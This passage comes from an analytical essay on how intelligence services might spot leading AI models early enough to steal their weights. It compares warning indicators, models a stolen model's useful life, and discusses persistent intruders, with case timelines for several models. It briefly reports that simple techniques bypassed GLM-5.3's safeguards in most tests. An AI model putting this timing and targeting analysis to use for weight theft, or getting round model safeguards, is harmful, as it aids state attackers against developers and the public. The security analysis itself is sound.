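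The Canadian record may not be typical of intelligence work. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. A service that doesn't check its forecasts about wars and elections is unlikely to know its error rate on AI models. Its leaders would have to decide whether to use their only access without knowing how much to trust the advice.

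### Secrecy and deception

A developer can hide test scores, the names of its projects and how it divides chips among them, but it has to tell customers something about a model to sell it. Secrecy therefore works best for a model the developer intends to keep for its own staff.

Secrecy and exaggeration make an outside assessment less accurate in different ways. In the earlier example, the indicator appears for 80% of exceptional models and 20% of the rest. If secrecy lowers the 80% to 40%, the service finds only 40 of the 100 exceptional models, and the probability that a model showing the indicator is exceptional falls from 31% to 18%. If developers instead hide nothing but exaggerate so much that the indicator appears for 60% of ordinary models, the service still finds 80 exceptional models, but that probability falls to 13%.

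Ordinary marketing already has some of this effect, but it protects a developer's best model only by accident. A deliberate campaign of deception would be expensive.

Customers give a company the most immediate reason to describe its models accurately. They test a model as soon as they can use it, and if the company exaggerated, they may doubt its next announcement. Understating a model's abilities would also lose sales, because a business choosing a supplier this year may sign with a rival that seems to be ahead.

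Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and regulators can punish it. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Neither firm built frontier models, and a developer that raises billions on false claims about an unreleased model would be risking far more. Understating a model's abilities could also be illegal if people believed the claim and sold their shares too cheaply as a result.

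California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer can remove sensitive details from a report, but it can't safely call a model harmless when its own tests show the opposite. Outsiders therefore have somewhat more reason to believe a developer's definite statements about how dangerous a model is.

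A company can still mislead people through careful wording, without saying anything false. Outside evaluators partly guard against this. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as it did for GPT-5. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, but says that the review changed none of its conclusions and did not soften its tone. Readers who trust METR can accept that, but they cannot check what it learned in confidence.

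States may have more freedom to deceive than companies. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI seem less advanced, so that the United States would see no need for sabotage. That would be rational, but Chinese developers also need to attract customers, and two have listed their shares in Hong Kong. The government could more easily hide a military project than persuade a commercial developer to understate its abilities.

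Secrecy may not make the world safer. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would deliberately make it hard for rivals to judge the state of its AI, but they admit that this is risky. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an opaque, heavily guarded race would cause panic. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might oppose the strongest security, RAND's level 5, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack has less reason to bomb it.

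Weak security is a poor way to reassure a rival, because it may also let the rival copy the weights. Agreed inspections could in principle show another government how a developer is using its chips without giving that government the model.

### The indicators compared

The timings below come from the cases described in earlier sections, often from only one case, so another model could be very different.

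| Indicator | How early it appears | What it identifies | Usual false alarm | Usual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Up to two years before the site opens | A company that will soon be able to train a larger model | The site serves customers, or the owner rents it to someone else | A developer with few chips and very good methods, such as DeepSeek |
| Estimate of training compute | About five months before release for GPT-4.5 | The largest model a company could have trained | A huge model that disappoints | A smaller model with better training, such as GPT-5 |
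| Job advertisements | Probably many months before a new project's results | The direction of a company's work | The project fails, or the staff are for existing products | The developer recruits people it already knows |
| A sudden end to publication | Possibly years before a result | A field that someone considers valuable | Competition, lawsuits or abandoned research | The developer never published much |
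| Executives' predictions | About ten months for OpenAI's research intern | A company and a rough date | Promotion, as with Behemoth | The executive understates progress or says nothing |
| Early safety announcement | About four weeks before release for Astra | A named model and one dangerous skill | Precautionary wording about a less capable model | The model crosses no threshold, or the developer stays silent |
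| Results from unreleased models | Sometimes months before release, as with OpenAI's Olympiad model | A company and something its models can do | One success picked from many attempts | The developer withholds the result, or the skill produces nothing it can publish |
| Code-named public test | About two weeks before release for GPT-4o | A model that answers short questions well | A version tuned to win votes | Skill at long tasks, or a model the developer tests only in private |
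| Leaked launch draft | 12 days before the announcement for Mythos | A named model and its developer's claims | Exaggerated marketing | Nothing leaks |
| Partners' experience | Several weeks before the announcement for Mythos | Performance on real work | Easy tasks, or a partner with something to sell | Skills the partners may not test, or a model only the staff can use |
| Private staff discussions | At any stage | Researchers' own opinion of a model | Excitement about an early result that doesn't last | Fragments that omit the important project |

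## How much time recognition gives the attacker

An early indicator is useful to an attacker only if he has time to steal the weights, get them running on his own chips and use the model before he could have an equally good one anyway. The dates of three well-known models show roughly how much time that leaves.

### Three models, dated

| | GPT-4 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
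| Training finished | August 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First internal use | Unknown | Early version in wide use from 24 February 2026 | Unknown |
| First public sign | 7 February 2023, without its name | 26 March 2026 | 7 August 2026, unless an earlier rumour was right |
| Official disclosure | 14 March 2023 | Existence confirmed 26 March, announced 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| First partner access | By autumn 2022 | Several weeks before the announcement, exact date unknown | Unknown for testers, 3 September 2026 for the first customers |
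| General release | 14 March 2023, to paying ChatGPT users | None by September 2026 | From 3 September 2026, in stages |

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before announcing it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, later wrote that in September 2022 OpenAI showed him an AI that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right on an advanced school biology exam. The public had little except rumours. One popular chart showed GPT-4 as having 100 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), a figure Sam Altman dismissed in January 2023.

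In February Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It told users only that the chatbot ran on an unnamed OpenAI model newer than ChatGPT's. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on it. The first good public sign of the model therefore came 35 days before its release.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos widely for 30 days when the draft announcement leaked, and for 42 days when Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI first warned the public about Astra 27 days before the rollout started, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the model had existed by then.

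A clue from July could have led an analyst to the wrong date. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying on 21 July that "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. That model was not Astra, but an analyst who read the August warning might reasonably have concluded that it was, and that he had been following Astra for over two weeks.

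### Subtracting the delays

The useful life of a stolen model is what remains after the thief's own delays:

$$\text{useful life} = E - (R + t_{\text{steal}} + t_{\text{use}})$$

*E* is the date when the attacker could have equal capability by other means. *R*, the recognition date, is when he has enough evidence to single out the model. The other two terms are the time he needs to steal it and the time he needs to put it into use. If the result is negative, the theft was pointless, at least for this purpose.

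Suppose that equal capability arrives 120 days after a model's announcement. The delays below are invented.

| Recognition | Time to steal | Time to put into use | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 60 days earlier | 30 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| Day of the announcement | 180 days | 30 days | None, 90 days too late |
| 60 days earlier | 180 days | 30 days | None, 30 days too late |

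Recognizing the model two months earlier doubles its useful life to the attacker if the theft is quick, but doesn't help if the theft takes six months. To benefit, an attacker who needs six months would have to recognize the model more than 90 days before its announcement, when it might not be finished.

A day saved at any stage of the theft helps the thief equally. He can install chips and hire engineers before he has chosen a model, since he will need them for any model, and this may be easier than improving his forecasts. Similarly, the defender can delay him as much by making the theft take a month longer as by hiding the model from him for another month, and the first approach doesn't prevent hospitals and banks from learning about the model.

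The thief doesn't know *E* when he commits, because it depends on models that other developers haven't released yet. Suppose it is equally likely to be 30, 120 or 210 days. If he recognizes the model on the day of its announcement and needs 60 days, he ends up with nothing, 60 days or 150 days, so he has a one in three chance of wasting his access. If he recognizes it 60 days earlier, he gets at least 30 days. Early recognition therefore also protects him against a rival's surprise release.

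A thief can also get equal capability by paying the developer to use the same model. A thief who chose Astra on 7 August and needed 60 days would have had it running on 6 October, more than a month after OpenAI started the rollout. If he wanted it for ordinary programming or research, he would have risked his access for something he could soon have bought. For hacking, which OpenAI restricted in the version it sold, *E* is the date when somebody offers an equally good model without such restrictions.

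### How long a lead lasts

According to Epoch AI, models stay at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If a thief recognizes a new leader on its release day and needs 60 days to get it running, another model will usually have overtaken it by then. To have it running by the end of the median seven weeks, he would have to recognize it about 11 days before release.

However, the ranking of the top models is partly noise. In Epoch AI's scores for models on sale, at least five other models held the lead between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for only two weeks. It scored 156.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which replaced it, scored 157.7, but the uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide. Few users would notice such a difference, and a spy agency wouldn't regret stealing the slightly older model.

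How soon anyone can download an equally good model matters more to a thief who doesn't care who is first. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month lag is about as long as the 120 days in the example.

Epoch got this figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

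The lag may be larger still. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to the public tests. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies don't always run them well.

### Catching up with Mythos at hacking

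General indexes are a poor measure of the skills a spy would want, so the hacking results are more useful. In an April test by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Other models soon caught up with Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. A thief who needed 60 days to steal and install Mythos would have had to recognize it by late February to use it before GPT-5.5 came out.

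An open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, followed in July. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement.

One success in ten isn't clearly worse than three in ten, because a model that succeeded 30% of the time in the long run would manage one or none in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. But Kimi K3 was weaker in other ways. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 tasks from ExploitBench, and it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average. By then they were also completing the simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

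The simulation is also easier than a real attack. It has no defenders, a model isn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the end. A model that completes it can probably attack a small, badly protected network once somebody has given it access. The simulation is therefore a poor test of the models a state would most want, which would have to get past professional defenders undetected.

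GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. When Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

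Anthropic supports export controls, so it may have reasons to stress how fast these skills are spreading. But the comparison also makes its own model look less special, which is a reason to take it seriously. From about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that equalled it on this test.

Broader measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of hacking ability and places the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from late August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. GLM-5.3 did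 better than any other openly available model in Irregular's tests but still trailed the leading closed models.

Later in the autumn some open models did better than closed ones. On 23 November the Israeli firm A Security published a test that used newly built web applications with 14 flaws each, so no model could have seen the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. The cheapest of the five commercial models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, cost $9.54 per confirmed flaw, compared with $0.81 for DeepSeek, although these figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan.

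Stealing a closed model for work of this kind would be a waste of effort. But A Security compared the open models with models that anybody can buy, and a thief would want something better. Another firm, Vals, tested an OpenAI model reserved for trusted partners. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, that model completed 81% of the tasks on average over two tests in simulated company networks, and DeepSeek completed 73%. The two did equally well on some tasks. An eight-point lead is small for a model that OpenAI keeps from the public, though simulated networks may be too easy to show what the OpenAI model could do.

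Open models can also do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The gap in hacking was also narrowing before these results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for models released in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, Z.AI's June model, was about as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier, and about as good overall as one released six months earlier. But UK AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

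### The months before release

All these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time when only the developer had the better model. If a closed model spends *a* days in use inside its company before the public learns of it, and the model that catches up spends *b* days inside its own, the gap between the two developers is

$$\text{internal gap} = \text{public lag} + a - b$$

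Mythos Preview was in wide use at Anthropic for 42 days before its announcement, and Z.AI had GLM-5.3 at least 14 days before the promised release of its weights. Adding the 42 days to the public lag of 143 days and subtracting the 14 gives an internal gap of at most 171 days. The actual gap depends on how long before 14 August GLM-5.3 was ready, which Z.AI hasn't said.

The figure that applies depends on the attacker. A Chinese service may be able to use Z.AI's models before the public can, so its figure should include *b*. A country without its own AI developers has to wait until the models can be downloaded, so *b* is zero and the gap is 185 days.

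Epoch AI notes that its estimate may be too low because the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. Rivals can't distil an unreleased model, so it probably keeps its lead longer than it would if released. AI Frontiers expected in 2025 that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen, partly for this reason.

The table shows how much of this time a thief could have used in the case of Mythos Preview. It treats 28 August as the date of equal capability in building attacks and again assumes that theft and installation take 60 days.

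| What the thief relied on | Recognition date | Days until 28 August | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source inside Anthropic | 24 February | 185 | 125 days |
| The leaked draft | 26 March | 155 | 95 days |
| The announcement | 7 April | 143 | 83 days |
| Epoch's review of the public evidence | 11 June | 78 | 18 days |

A service that acted on the leaked draft would have had 95 days, only 12 more than one that waited for the announcement. Waiting for Epoch's review would have shown it that the draft was broadly true, but would have used up 77 of those days. A service in a hurry would probably have risked acting on the draft.

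The row for the inside source overstates the attacker's advantage. In February, Anthropic's staff were using the early version, which was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. A thief who stole it immediately would have had more days with a worse model, and GPT-5.5 went on sale on almost the same day he could first have run his copy.

These figures also depend on the test used. If open models trail by six to seven months in hacking, an open model equal to Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November instead of August, and a reader of the leak would have had about 135 to 166 days. With the August date, even the inside source's 185 days would have been too few if the theft took six months.

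### A thief who is already inside

A service with lasting access to a developer's systems can avoid forecasting by reading test results as staff record them, or by taking each new model as it appears and deciding later which one was worth having.

States have kept that kind of access for long periods. In an operation discovered in December 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service used SolarWinds software to open a way into about 18,000 organizations. They then actively used that access in more than 200 they had selected, according to Sella Nevo. Nobody detected them for about 14 months. At seven weeks per leader, that would be long enough for eight or nine models to become the world's best and be overtaken.

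Taking them all would be dangerous, though, because every theft is another chance for the developer to notice. If the risk of discovery is 20% per theft, the chance of being discovered is 49% after three thefts and 67% after five. On average, the thief gets five models before losing access, assuming he keeps the one he is caught taking. At 50% per theft he gets two, and if every theft is discovered he gets only one and has to choose well. The risk per theft would probably also grow, since a developer that suspects something is wrong will look harder.

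The objection therefore holds for a thief who runs a low risk of discovery each time. He can steal a decent model today and replace it when a clearly better one appears, so he loses little by misjudging one of them. The objection is much weaker for a thief who expects to be discovered the first time. Leading companies' security has been rated at or just below level 3, which makes low-risk theft plausible, though nobody has shown publicly that any state faces so low a risk.

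Even an attacker with access has to choose which model to steal. In July 2025 an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. An attacker looking at a list like that would have to know which models were old versions, small experiments or failures. Internal test results would help a lot, but METR had OpenAI's full cooperation and still couldn't settle on one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

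A careful intruder might also prefer to read for a while before taking anything. He would then recognize the model on about the same day as the developer's staff. For GPT-4, that could have been five or six months before the first good public sign. But he may lose his hidden access while he waits.

### A model that stays dangerous

The formula assigns no value to a stolen model once an equally capable one is available, which leaves out Nevo's point that a model capable of serious harm stays capable of it. Nevo also thinks that even in competition between countries, a theft could put the country that stole the model years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That was more plausible when he said it in 2024, after rivals had needed about a year to match GPT-4, than it is now that open-weight models lag by four to seven months.

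His point about harm is stronger, and it changes what *E* should mean. A country competing for the lead loses its advantage when rivals have an equally good model. Someone planning an attack can't replace the stolen model with a better one that refuses to help him, so it keeps its value until he can get an equally capable model without working safeguards. If nobody ever releases one, the stolen model keeps its value indefinitely.

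By October, somebody had released a model, GLM-5.3, with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in the spring would have been as dangerous in October as in May, but the theft would have added much less to the overall danger by then, because people could do similar things without stealing a model.

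Defenders also reduce a stolen model's value for hacking by fixing flaws before the thief can use them. According to Fasano and colleagues, organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A thief with the same model would tend to find many of the same flaws, and those already fixed would be useless. This loss of value is slow, because flaws still have to be fixed after they are found and many organizations install updates late or never. A model's value for making biological weapons doesn't decline this way, because human biology can't be patched like software. A developer that worries mainly about such weapons therefore can't count on the next release to make an old theft harmless, and has reason to guard its retired models too.

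A stolen model can have lasting results even if it is useful only briefly. A service that had a better hacking model than anyone else for 60 days could use it to copy documents, read messages it had collected years earlier, or break into networks and stay there after the model was out of date.
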